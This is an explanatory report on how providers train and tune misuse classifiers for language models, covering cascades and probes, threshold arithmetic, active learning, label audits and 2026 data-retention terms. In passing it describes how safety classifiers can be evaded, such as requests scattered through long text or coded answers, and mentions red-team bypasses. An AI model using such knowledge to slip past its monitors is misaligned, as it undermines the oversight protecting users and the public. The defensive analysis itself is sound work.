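# Training misuse classifiers for deployed language models when abuse data cannot be kept

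## What is a misuse classifier, and what data does it need?

A misuse classifier is a model that scores the prompts users send to a language model, and the outputs it returns, for attempts to use it for harm. Most are separate, smaller models, but some are little more than a weighted sum of the main model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing each word. Providers run them because training a model to refuse harmful requests is not reliable enough by itself. Users keep finding jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting that get the model to give help it would normally refuse.

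When Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it described the classifiers around the model as "separate AI systems that detect potential misuse". The main model can also refuse requests. Anthropic's programming interface returns the same "refusal" code in both cases, but a second field shows which classifier caused a block. One practical difference is that a provider can repair a classifier quickly. On June 12, 2026, the US government put export controls on Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around its safeguards. By June 30, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but also flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests.

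### Where the classifier sits

An input classifier checks the prompt before the main model has produced anything, so it can stop a request with little computation. But a user may scatter the request through a long, harmless-looking text, so that nothing seems wrong until the model begins to answer. An output classifier scores the answer as it streams, a few tokens (word fragments) at a time, and can cut it off midway. However, an answer in coded language may look harmless to a classifier that doesn't see the question.

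*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared that pair with a single exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the prompt that led to it. Red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its failures, tried to extract answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries against the pair and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, a bit under half the rate. A rate based on two findings is uncertain, and the systems guarded different Claude models, but the lower rate fits the reasoning.

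The exchange classifier also needed 50% more computing power, so providers now arrange classifiers in a cascade. The first stage uses little computing power to score all traffic, and passes anything suspicious to a more demanding second stage. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage because it doesn't refuse requests itself. In December 2025 Cunningham and colleagues ran a cascade on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a shadow deployment, a trial that scores requests without acting on them. Its first stage was a linear probe, the weighted sum over activations mentioned above, which adds almost no computation because the main model computes the activations anyway. The probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic, and the full cascade flagged 0.05%. The cascade needed 3.5% of the computing power of the older pair of input and output classifiers.

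Fable 5's cyber safeguards have the same two stages, as SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* reported from the model's documentation. Google DeepMind uses probes too. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes one that scores prompts for cyberattack requests. The probe decides alone when its score is very low or very high, and a full language model judges the cases in between, which are about 8% of the total in the paper's best setting.

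All of these work during the conversation. A classifier can also run offline over stored logs, where it can connect requests that look harmless individually. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the examples of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one gets through, and of espionage and extortion campaigns that show up only across many requests. Only offline checking requires retention, which means storing prompts and outputs after the model has answered.

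### What happens after a flag

A classifier gives a score, and the provider sets the threshold above which traffic is flagged. The strictest response is to block flagged traffic, but Anthropic used a milder one for Fable 5. When a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its outputs), the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user was notified. Anthropic reported that under 5% of sessions had any such fallback. A cautious threshold is easier to accept with this approach because a harmless user flagged by mistake still gets a decent answer. These classifiers supplemented older ones that block a narrower set of chemical and biological weapons requests, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

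The fallbacks have changed since launch. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, which also covers the newer Fable 5.1 and 5.2, lists Opus 4.8 as the fallback for offensive cybersecurity only. Biology and chemistry requests go to the newer Opus 5, as do some requests about building frontier language models. Attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning have no fallback. The classifiers also score files, search results and anything else that enters the model's context, so text the user never typed can trigger them.

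Other responses apply to the account. OpenAI tells developers who build on its models that it may hold back a user's streamed answer while it runs further checks, and may block the user after a high-confidence violation. If an organisation's requests keep reaching high risk levels, the organisation gets errors and a warning email. If those requests continue, usually for more than seven days, the organisation loses access to the model.

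A flag can also lead to human review. For its most capable models, Anthropic lets a small group of approved reviewers open a conversation after an automated flag. The reviewer's verdict settles the case and also provides a label for real traffic, which is the kind of data a classifier needs for training.

### Labels, scores and thresholds

A labelled example is a piece of traffic with a verdict attached: 1 for harmful, 0 for harmless. Training adjusts the classifier's parameters until its scores fit the verdicts. In the setup of Kramár and colleagues, the probe computes a number f(X) from the activations X and adds a learned constant b. A sigmoid function σ then squeezes the sum into a score between 0 and 1. The training loss, cross-entropy, grows steeply when a confident score turns out wrong. In use, the rule is to flag whenever

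σ(f(X) + b) > τ

where τ is the threshold.

Streaming complicates this, because the label covers a whole exchange while the classifier has to score every token. An exchange that ends in weapons advice may open with an ordinary question. Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's output over 16 tokens and, in training, give most weight to the positions where the probe is most confident of harm. The weighting lets the probe give the harmless opening a low score without penalty, and the averaging keeps one stray high score from flagging the whole conversation.

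The verdicts need rules behind them. For cybersecurity, Anthropic trains its classifiers to tell apart four categories:

- prohibited uses, such as ransomware
- high-risk dual use, such as developing exploits or penetration testing
- low-risk dual use, such as scanning publicly accessible systems
- benign work, such as debugging and installing patches

The first two are meant to be blocked on Fable 5, along with a large fraction of the third. A penetration test can be paid work for one user and an attack for another, and the text of the request often does not show which. So the label "harmful" in a training set depends partly on the provider's rules, which change. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company rewrote its biology rules in August 2026 to exempt benign uses, produced new training data from them and retrained the classifier. Biology fallbacks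 fell by about 85% in its tests, but that figure does not separate the effect of a more accurate classifier from the effect of a narrower rule.

The threshold τ is a separate choice. A lower τ catches more misuse but also blocks more harmless requests. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this band of requests a "safety margin" and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

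### The arithmetic of rare harms

Four quantities describe how well a classifier does at a given threshold. The false positive rate is the share of harmless traffic that it wrongly flags. Recall is the share of real misuse that it flags, and the false negative rate is the remainder, one minus recall. Precision is the share of flagged traffic that really is misuse. Prevalence, the share of all traffic that is real misuse, belongs to the traffic and not to the classifier, but precision depends on it heavily:

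precision = (prevalence × recall) / (prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate)

Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reported in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* that 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled at OpenAI included self-harm. At that prevalence, 1,000,000 prompts would include 400 real cases. A classifier with 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate would catch 360 of them, but it would also flag about 1,000 of the other 999,600 prompts. Only 360 of its roughly 1,360 flags would be correct, a precision of about 26%, even though it would wrongly flag only one in 1,000 harmless prompts.

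The same classifier looks better or worse as prevalence changes. The other two rows also use figures from Markov and colleagues: 0.09% for self-harm in a separate random sample, and 0.017% for hateful content with threats.

| Prevalence | Real cases per million | Caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09% | 900 | 810 | about 1,000 | 45% |
| 0.04% | 400 | 360 | about 1,000 | 26% |
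| 0.017% | 170 | 153 | about 1,000 | 13% |

These are old rates for particular harms and don't measure the prevalence of weapons or hacking requests today, but the same mechanism applies to those requests. To reach 90% precision in the middle row without losing recall, the false positive rate would have to drop to 0.004%, or one false alarm in 25,000 harmless prompts. Accuracy hides this problem, because a classifier that never flags anything would still label 99.96% of the prompts in that row correctly.

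Real positives for the training data are scarce, so finding those 400 cases by random sampling would mean reading about a million prompts. OpenAI instead used the previous classifier's scores to help choose which prompts people labelled. The harmless training examples need as much care as the harmful ones, because nearly all false alarms come from ordinary traffic. Measuring the false positive rate also takes many harmless prompts. At a true rate of 0.1%, a test set of 1,000 harmless prompts yields one false alarm on average, too few to tell 0.1% from 0.3%. A set of 100,000 would yield about 100, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20%.

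The harmless examples must also resemble what users send. Kramár and colleagues use random user traffic, with personal data removed, as harmless examples. When they set the threshold, they count a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. One of their probes, trained only on short prompts, wrongly flagged 0.3% of short harmless prompts and 7.76% of very long ones. The probe they selected for further tests flagged 0.7% of ordinary prompts but 6.71% of short, legitimate security requests that superficially resemble attacks.

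Public conversations are only a rough substitute for a deployed model's traffic. Cunningham and colleagues set two of their systems to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and the same systems refused 0.073% and 0.038% of Anthropic's production traffic. Those refusals include both correct and mistaken flags, so the production figures set an upper limit on the false positive rate but don't measure recall.

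### Storing, reading and two kinds of training

People arguing about this data tend to conflate four separate acts. Scoring a request does not itself require any of them, because a classifier can score the request while the provider's servers process it, without keeping a copy.

Under zero data retention (ZDR), a contract term, the provider does not store prompts or outputs after processing a request, subject to stated exceptions. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the company replaced ZDR with 30 days' retention for its most capable models in June 2026. It has since restored ZDR for eligible customers while it builds a system that keeps the logs in cloud infrastructure the customer controls.

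A provider can store conversations that its staff are not allowed to read. This is the default for the 30-day logs. Anthropic allows human review only through a controlled path, for example after an automated flag, and records every access in a log that reviewers cannot alter.

When a safety classifier is trained on user conversations, what it learns from them can outlast the stored copies. For its consumer products, Anthropic reserves the right to train models for its Safeguards team on conversations flagged for safety review. It lists this use separately from the user's choice to let chats improve Claude, so a user who declines that option has not ruled out safety training on flagged conversations.

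When people ask whether a company "trains on their data", most mean training the main model. Anthropic promises not to use data retained from business traffic on Fable 5 to train new Claude models, or for any purpose unrelated to safety. This wording allows work on safeguards, and the company lists finding new attacks and reducing false positives among the uses. A customer can therefore accept storage but refuse human reading, or accept a safety classifier but refuse any contribution to the next Claude.

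How much real traffic improves a classifier is partly an open question. Markov and colleagues found that models trained on public datasets did poorly on OpenAI's production traffic. Cunningham and colleagues trained classifiers on synthetic data, which is written by a model instead of taken from users. Those classifiers still withstood long red-teaming, but Cunningham and colleagues say that data closer to production traffic would likely improve them. The most useful examples would be recent, real attempts at harm, along with the legitimate requests from security teams, hospitals and laboratories that most resemble them. These conversations are also among the most sensitive a provider handles and are under the tightest restrictions, since customers have the most reason to keep the provider from storing, reading or training on them.

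## How do providers train and update classifiers from logged traffic?

A provider that can use its logs trains classifiers in a loop. The current classifier scores new traffic, people label a small part of it, and the provider adds the labeled examples to the training set for the next classifier. The fullest public account of such a loop is still Markov and colleagues' paper on OpenAI's moderation system. That system scored text for sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment, with extra scores for the most severe forms of the first three. The paper dates from the time of GPT-3 and covers different harms from the weapons and hacking requests discussed above, but it describes each step of the loop, while Anthropic's recent system cards cover classifier training in a few paragraphs.

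### Choosing what to label

OpenAI began with a large random draw from production traffic, masked anything that might identify a person, and ran the most recent classifier over the result. From this scored pool it took three samples in parallel:

- a random sample, which keeps part of the training data in the same proportions as the traffic
- a random choice among texts that scored above a threshold in some category, which are likely to be harmful
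- the texts with scores closest to 0.5, where the classifier is least certain

Active learning, which uses a classifier's own scores to choose what people label, misses harm that the classifier confidently scores as harmless. High-scoring texts resemble misuse the classifier already detects, and uncertain texts lie near its current decision boundary. Only the random sample can reveal the missed harm, and it does so very slowly when the harm is rare.

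OpenAI then merged the samples and weighted each group of texts that shared a metadata value by the square root of the group's size. If 10,000 of the selected texts share one value and 100 share another, sampling in proportion to size would draw 100 texts from the large group for every one from the small group. The square root reduces that to 10, so the large group no longer uses up nearly the whole labelling budget. OpenAI also changed the mix of the three samples over time, depending on which categories most needed improvement.

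### Labelling, and checking the labels

Annotators hired through vendors read and labelled the selected texts. OpenAI held regular sessions with them to discuss ambiguous cases and texts on which annotators and its own auditors disagreed, then rewrote the instructions. Vague instructions had left annotators to rely on their own judgement, which led to inconsistent labels that interfered with the classifier's training.

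Auditing random labels would have shown little, because nearly all of them are "harmless" and nearly all of those are right. Markov and colleagues instead had auditors check 20 texts per category: 10 that annotators had labelled harmful, and 10 that the classifier scored above 50%. The first ten expose harmless texts labelled as harmful. The second ten help to show what annotators missed. Taking the auditors' verdicts as correct, OpenAI computed the annotators' F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R:

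F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Twenty texts are enough to show that annotators have misunderstood a category, but they give only a rough estimate of how often annotators err. The half of the check that measures recall also depends on the classifier, because a harmful text that both the annotator and the classifier missed is unlikely to be among the 20.

In a second check, OpenAI looked for wrong labels already in the training set. It split the set in two, trained a separate classifier on each half, and used each classifier to score the other half, because a classifier can memorise wrong labels in its own training data and reproduce them. OpenAI then listed the texts whose score and label disagreed. Auditors read a random sample of the list, and if more than 30% of the sample was mislabelled, annotators relabelled the whole list.

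Even with correct labels, a classifier can learn to treat harmless words as signs of abuse. One public dataset had 21 examples containing the phrase "all immigrants", of which 17 were hateful, and a classifier trained on it could score the phrase alone as hate. To find such shortcuts, OpenAI deleted words from training texts one by one for as long as the classifier's score stayed above 0.8. This cut the average text from 722 characters to 16. About 97% of the remaining fragments were unsafe. The rest included stray punctuation and some long fragments, which suggested that the classifier had memorised whole examples. Fixing a shortcut requires harmless training texts that contain the same words.

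### What active learning gained

Markov and colleagues measured the benefit of active learning by running the loop twice, once with active learning and once with purely random selection. Both runs started from 6,000 labelled public examples. In each of three rounds, the current classifier scored 500,000 production texts, and annotators labelled about 2,000 of them.

| Category | Share of random sample | Share with active learning | Ratio |
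|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 17.1 |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% | 20.7 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.24% | 2.42% | 10.1 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 20.6 |
| Hate with threats | 0.03% | 0.67% | 22.3 |
| Any harmful category | 3.4% | about 40% | about 12 |

For threatening hate, labeling 2,000 randomly chosen texts would yield less than one example on average, while labeling 2,000 chosen by active learning would yield about 13. This 22-fold ratio is uncertain, though. If the percentages cover all three rounds, random sampling produced about two such texts among 6,000, and one more or one fewer would have changed the ratio a lot. The finding that every category gained at least tenfold is better supported than the size of the largest gain.

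The extra examples also produced better classifiers. Markov and colleagues measured this with the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which plots precision against recall at each threshold. AUPRC is 1 for a perfect classifier and roughly equals the prevalence for one that scores at random. After three rounds, active learning had improved every category more than random selection had, with improvements of up to tenfold for rare categories. Because AUPRC cannot exceed 1, a tenfold improvement is possible only from a score of 0.1 or lower. The test set was also small for measuring rare categories. It had about 5,500 production texts, and a purely random set of that size would contain around five cases of self-harm.

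### Public data, and traffic without labels

A classifier trained on about 90,000 labelled public texts had a low starting AUPRC of 0.063 for self-harm on OpenAI's production traffic. The score was low because the public texts were mostly short and often came from Wikipedia or Twitter, while production texts were usually much longer and often contained few-shot prompts, which show the model several worked examples before the actual request.

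Public datasets are also labelled under someone else's rules. On a public test set that OpenAI had labelled itself, its classifier scored 0.80 for hate, while Perspective, a comment-moderation tool from Google's Jigsaw unit, scored 0.69. On Jigsaw's own dataset of toxic comments, Perspective scored 0.98 and OpenAI's classifier 0.93, although the two sets of categories match only approximately. So even a very large public dataset would not have taught the classifier OpenAI's own definitions.

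OpenAI had far more traffic than it could label, and tried to use the unlabelled part through domain-adversarial training. The idea is to make the classifier rely on features that look alike in public texts and production traffic, so that what it learns from the labelled public texts carries over. The system has three parts. A feature extractor f_z turns a text x into a list of numbers, a classifier f_c predicts the categories from that list, and a critic f_d turns the list into a single number. The critic's loss is the gap between its average output on the two sources:

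L_d = | average of f_d(f_z(x)) over public texts − average of f_d(f_z(x)) over production texts |

With θ_z, θ_c and θ_d for the parameters of the three parts, and L_c for the ordinary classification loss on labelled texts, training then solves

min over θ_z, θ_c of { L_c + λ · max over θ_d of L_d }

The inner maximisation adjusts the critic to make the gap as wide as possible. The outer minimisation adjusts the extractor and classifier to classify the labelled texts correctly and keep the gap small even for the best critic. A feature that only marks a text as a tweet widens the gap, so training suppresses it. OpenAI set the weight λ to 0.01 and kept every critic parameter between −0.01 and 0.01. Without the limits on the parameters, scaling up the critic's output could widen the gap indefinitely. With this restriction, the gap approximates the Wasserstein distance, a measure of how far one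 distribution must move to match another.

Training uses the production texts only in L_d, which requires no labels. OpenAI used 100,000 of these texts in the experiment. The table gives the AUPRC on production traffic, averaged over three training runs.

| Category | Public labels only | With unlabelled traffic added | With 60,000 labelled production texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.281 | 0.621 |
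| Graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.453 | 0.443 |
| Hate with threats | 0.393 | 0.643 | 0.851 |
| Hate, all | 0.417 | 0.491 | 0.843 |
| Sexual content | 0.698 | 0.730 | 0.943 |

The classifier in the last column was trained without adversarial training. Its training set also included 69,000 synthetic texts, but adding those alone raised the self-harm score only to 0.086, so the labelled traffic accounted for most of the improvement in that category. Unlabelled traffic closed about two fifths of the gap for self-harm and about a sixth for hate, and it worked as well as labelled traffic for graphic violence.

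The method added little once OpenAI had labelled traffic to train on. The score for self-harm rose from 0.621 to 0.632 and for graphic violence from 0.443 to 0.533, but the score for hate fell from 0.843 to 0.818. Markov and colleagues suspect that training had not found features that work very well for both sources. Another possible reason is that the objective makes the overall distributions of the two sources similar, although a training set usually has a much larger share of harmful text than live traffic does. The method helped most when OpenAI had no labelled traffic, which is also the position of a provider that may process its traffic but not let anyone read it.

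### How providers train classifiers now

According to the system card Anthropic published for Fable 5.1 in September 2026, the company trained the model's cybersecurity classifiers on exchanges that broke its rules, which it altered to resemble the jailbreaks that worried it most. It then repeatedly added new attacks written by automated red-teamers. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model acts as an agent, because these make large-scale abuse possible. SC Media reported that the Fable 5 system card also described using rule-breaking exchanges and automated attacks. Neither the Fable 5.1 system card nor SC Media's report makes clear whether the original exchanges came from customers, paid testers or a model.

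Human labelling also seems to matter less than it did at OpenAI. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no labels in their probe's synthetic training data with graded scores from a larger classifier, but the results were similar. A quarter of the training set was enough, and more examples of the same sort did not improve the probe. This suggests that the quantity of such data was no longer limiting its performance, which fits their view that data closer to production traffic could help.

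According to its published work, Google DeepMind used real traffic as harmless training examples for the Gemini probes described earlier. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, which describes a fast first-stage classifier that decides only whether content relates to biology. Training data is easier to obtain for a topic classifier like this than for one that detects harm, because ordinary biology texts can serve as positive examples.

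The clearest use of live traffic in the Fable 5.1 card is in testing. For one test, Anthropic took traffic that its monitoring probes had picked up and sampled requests that asked for software vulnerabilities to be found. A language model graded them using an aggregation method meant to protect users' privacy. For a second test, Anthropic sampled cybersecurity traffic from two older models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5's did.

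These tests show how the classifiers treat real defensive work, which invented prompts could easily misrepresent. They are less useful for measuring missed attacks, because the vulnerability test could not include attacks that the monitoring probes failed to flag. The test also contains wrong labels wherever the grading model misclassified a request. On a separate set of harmful examples, Fable 5.1's classifiers scored at the top of the scale, so that set can no longer show whether a future classifier is better.

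### Silent tests on live traffic

A provider can run a new classifier in shadow mode before letting it block anything, so that a badly set threshold doesn't inconvenience users. Anthropic did this for a month with the cascade on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Providers can set the thresholds using other data. For an earlier cascade, Cunningham and colleagues set the second stage to flag 0.1% of the public WildChat conversations when used alone. They set the first stage's threshold low enough to send the vast majority of attacks from internal red-teaming to the second stage. Providers can then measure the real refusal rate on live traffic. For the single exchange classifier that Cunningham and colleagues built, this rate was less than half the WildChat estimate.

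A provider can calculate the flag rate at any threshold from live traffic scores alone, without labels or the text of the requests. If it has scored 1,000,000 requests and will accept 500 flags, it sets the threshold just below the 500th-highest score. But a person or a model has to review the 500 flagged requests to determine how many are real misuse. This review measures precision but not recall, because it doesn't show how much misuse is among the other 999,500 requests.

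Attackers don't respond to a classifier that takes no visible action, so a silent test can make it look more robust than it will be after launch. Anthropic faced this problem when it limited the use of Fable 5 for frontier language model development, at first without telling users. The developer and blogger Simon Willison quotes the company's explanation that a visible safeguard has to be robust because users can probe it, while a hidden one can be narrower and cause very few false positives. Anthropic then made these safeguards visible too and called hiding them "the wrong tradeoff".

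Testing on live traffic can also reveal bugs in the software around the classifier. Cunningham and colleagues found during development that such bugs could work as jailbreaks even when the classifier itself was sound. They recommend testing the system end to end, and a shadow deployment tests much of it under real conditions.

### Changing the classifier after launch

Anthropic (2025) says in its Transparency Hub that it regularly updates its classifiers based on how people use its models.

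Fable 5 launched on June 9, 2026 with deliberately cautious classifier thresholds. Anthropic gave a fallback rate at launch of under 5% of sessions. This is not comparable with the 0.05% from the shadow test on Sonnet 4.5, which counts single requests and covers a much narrower set of topics. A long session gives the classifiers many chances to trigger, and Fable 5 at first fell back on most requests about biology and chemistry. Anthropic said that waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

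The first change, the June classifier, made the safeguards stricter. Anthropic developed it in less than three weeks in response to a single outside report, from the Amazon researchers. According to Anthropic, every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the one working exploit in the report. So the company accepted more false alarms to block what it considered routine defensive work.

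In August, Anthropic narrowed its biology classifier. It rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from internal and external experts, and described benign uses in detail so that the training data could reflect them. After retraining, it checked that the classifier still generally triggered on harmful requests and dual-use research. Questions about lab results and symptoms now mostly get through, but requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back to a weaker model. The 85% drop in biology fallbacks therefore mainly helps patients, students and clinicians, and helps professional researchers much less.

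With Fable 5.1, released in September, Anthropic began to allow searches for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders usually have. It kept blocking them in compiled programs, where such searches are more often used for attacks. The company reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, though part of the drop may again come from the narrower rules. The safeguards still triggered more often than those on the less capable Opus 5, because Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for the stronger model.

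This caution measurably lowers performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% with its normal safeguards, while Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards for vetted users, scored 60.9%. Logan Kelly, who reports these scores on the site of the software vendor Waxell, also points out that fewer interruptions mean less screening, and that the customer does not control the setting.

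Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes the same division, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable and access to Mythos by application. On its help page for all three Fable versions, Anthropic still promises to reduce false positives. It also expects to revise the list of what the cyber classifiers should block in response to feedback and what it learns from real use.

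### What each step needs

The steps differ in how much of a customer's traffic they require. In the table, "content" means the text of requests and answers, whether or not a person reads it. Unflagged traffic has its own column because it comes almost entirely from harmless users, and a provider that stores only flagged traffic has none of it.

| Step | What it uses | Labels | Random unflagged traffic |
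|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing a random pool and masking personal data | Stored content | No | Yes |
| Scoring the pool | Content, only while scoring | No | Yes |
| Picking high-scoring texts | Scores to pick them, content to label them | No | No |
| Picking uncertain texts | Scores to pick them, content to label them | No | No, but many may be unflagged |
| Square-root reweighting | Metadata | No | No |
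| Labelling and audits | Content that a person or model reads | Produces them | For the random sample |
| Cross-check for wrong labels | Stored training set | Yes | No |
| Domain-adversarial training | Content that nobody has to read | On public texts only | Yes |
| Silent test of the flag rate, choice of threshold | Scores only | No | Scores, not content |
| Measuring precision | Content of flagged traffic | Yes | No |
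| Measuring recall | Content of flagged and unflagged traffic | Yes | Yes |
| Repairing a reported bypass | The reported attack and variations on it | Yes | To check for new false alarms |
| Narrowing the rules | New rules, and harmless content that was wrongly flagged | Yes, under the new rules | No |

Some entries describe the usual method rather than a requirement. For example, a provider can use public conversations to repair a bypass and check for false alarms, but those conversations differ from its own traffic. A provider that masks names still needs the content of conversations, because the classifier has to learn from what users asked for.

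OpenAI met the most demanding requirements by asking customers for consent. Markov and colleagues report that every customer whose data was used for training had consented and that customers could opt out. They considered the risk of leaking training data extremely low because the finished classifier produces scores and cannot write text. That argument applies only to the classifier. OpenAI still had to store the texts, and annotators still had to read them.

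## What have providers promised to keep, delete and train on?

OpenAI's training loop worked because its customers had agreed to let the company store and read their traffic. Under most business contracts in 2026, however, the provider keeps little or nothing unless a classifier flags a request, the customer agrees to storage, or the provider considers the model especially dangerous.

### The terms in December 2026

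According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company keeps no conversation content from its API by default, except for all traffic to what it calls Covered Models (Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, and the matching versions of Mythos), which it keeps for 30 days. Pogorelec reported in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) that, since November, eligible businesses can instead hold the logs in their own cloud storage under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), where automated systems monitor the logs but no Anthropic employee can read them.

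According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), eligible business customers can have ZDR even on the company's most capable models. Google stores only prompts that its classifiers flag as suspicious, according to Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring* (last updated September 2025). Amazon Bedrock is a cloud service that runs models from many developers, and its terms vary by model, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* and *Data retention*. The Microsoft row below covers only Claude models on Microsoft Foundry, a similar service. Anthropic's terms apply to these models because Anthropic processes the data.

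| Service | Customers | What the provider stores | For how long | Who may read it | May it train safety classifiers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude apps on personal plans | Consumer | Prompts and outputs | Up to 2 years if flagged, under older terms | Safety reviewers, after a flag | Yes, if flagged |
| Anthropic, most Claude models | Business | Nothing by default, but may keep flagged content | Up to 2 years | Not specified | Only with the customer's permission |
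| Anthropic, Covered Models | Business | All prompts and outputs | 30 days, or up to 2 years if flagged | A few approved reviewers, for example after a flag | Unclear |
| Anthropic, Covered Models with EFS | Business | Nothing, because the customer holds the logs | A rolling window | The customer's staff | No |
| OpenAI, with ZDR | Business | Only images flagged as apparent child sexual abuse | Not specified | OpenAI staff, those images only | Only if the customer opts in |
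| Google Cloud, Google's models on Vertex AI | Business | Flagged prompts | Up to 30 days | Authorised Google staff | No |
| Microsoft Foundry, Claude models | Business | Same as Anthropic | Same as Anthropic | Same as Anthropic | Same as Anthropic |
| AWS, Fable models on Bedrock | Business | All prompts and outputs | Up to 30 days | AWS staff | AWS lists no such use |
| AWS, OpenAI's closed models on Bedrock | Business | Flagged traffic | Up to 30 days | AWS mentions only automated checks | AWS lists no such use |
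| AWS, older Claude models on Bedrock | Business | Nothing | – | – | – |

Zero data retention (ZDR) has exceptions. If Anthropic's automated systems flag a conversation, the company may keep it for up to two years, even if the customer has ZDR. Anthropic's older terms, in *Data input controls and audit*, set a 90-day limit for flagged business prompts. OpenAI makes a much narrower exception for images that may show child sexual abuse, which it keeps so that staff can review and report them. Its staff cannot read a ZDR customer's text, even after a flag.

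Some features also need storage and so fall outside ZDR. Anthropic keeps batch jobs, which process many requests in the background, for 29 days and uploaded files until the customer deletes them or they expire. The interface doesn't always stop a ZDR customer from using these features by mistake.

Google's customers can ask to opt out of prompt logging, and those who pay by invoice are exempt by default. Invoiced customers tend to be larger companies, so Google's log of suspicious prompts probably over-represents smaller ones.

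AWS gives conflicting descriptions of human review of Fable traffic. Its abuse detection page limits review to traffic that a classifier has flagged, but its retention page says AWS staff may review any request. A law firm would care about the difference, because the second version lets AWS staff read its conversations even if no classifier has flagged them.

### Which promises cover classifiers

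Many of these promises refer to "models" or "training" in general, which can leave it unclear whether they cover a misuse classifier.

Google promises to log prompts only to investigate possible violations, and not to use the logged prompts to train or fine-tune any AI model. If a Google employee finds a new kind of attack in the log, the company can suspend the customer, but it can't add the prompt to a classifier's training set. The user traffic that helped train the Gemini probes presumably came from products with different terms.

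Anthropic's consumer terms are the most permissive in the table. They allow safety training on flagged chats even after a user opts out of training. An older version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* was even more permissive. Under it, Anthropic removed the user's ID from flagged material and then trained both its classifiers and "internal generative models" on it, but could restore the link to the user to enforce its rules. OpenAI also lets consumers opt out of training.

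Anthropic has promised business customers that it won't train new Claude models on retained Fable traffic. Its current developer documentation goes further and rules out any "model training" without the customer's express permission. A classifier is a model, so read literally, this broader promise forbids training one on a customer's traffic without permission. But Anthropic has also said that it stores the traffic partly to reduce false positives. It could do some of that without training, for example by moving a threshold or rewriting a rule after reading wrongly flagged requests. It is unclear whether Anthropic may also train a classifier on those requests.

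Anthropic doesn't receive Bedrock traffic. AWS keeps it and lists only abuse detection and human review as purposes. If a classifier misses an attack there, the record is in AWS's logs, which Anthropic cannot see even though it is the company best placed to retrain the classifier.

EFS is the only arrangement with terms that explicitly cover classifiers. According to Pogorelec, data in EFS is not used to train models or classifiers. So if a customer moves from ordinary 30-day retention to EFS, Anthropic can still look for attacks in that customer's traffic but can't train on it.

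### June 2026: 30 days for everyone

On June 9, when it launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic announced that it would keep all traffic to "Mythos-class" models for 30 days, whether customers bought access directly or through a cloud provider. It said it needed the data to catch new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests, and to reduce false positives. Consumers saw no change, because Anthropic already stored their chats.

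The new rule overrode existing zero-retention agreements for any traffic sent to these models, and customers could not opt out, as Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) pointed out. Forrester also noted that the 30-day period matched one in a White House order on sharing frontier models with the government, and suggested that safety monitoring now sat close to "potential government visibility". The matching period is weak evidence for this, because the order covers access to models before their release, not to customers' logs.

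Some of the sharpest objections came from Bedrock users, whose data had always stayed inside AWS. To use Fable 5, they had to turn on a setting that let AWS share their prompts and outputs with Anthropic. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reports that Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, argued that Bedrock's whole value had been its neutrality between companies and model developers. He also complained that the setting went live in the same minute as the models, with no warning to security teams. Administrators could block the setting across their organisation, but AWS explained how only in an obscure subsection of its documentation.

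One healthcare user pointed out that their company had a business associate agreement with AWS, the contract it needed before sharing patient data, but had none with Anthropic. A German user called the rule a "deal breaker". Farris also worried that American authorities could demand European companies' retained data from Anthropic. AWS is an American company too, so that exposure was not entirely new. The larger change was that authorities would now be able to demand 30 days of stored prompts.

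Not every customer objected. Anthropic's announcement of the policy, *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, included endorsements from the security chiefs of Databricks and Stripe. Anthropic chose which customers to quote, though, and Stripe later welcomed the chance to keep the logs in its own AWS account.

Three days into the dispute, Anthropic asked AWS to withdraw both models for all users to comply with the US export controls. The retention rule applied again when the models returned.

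### How the exception to deletion changed

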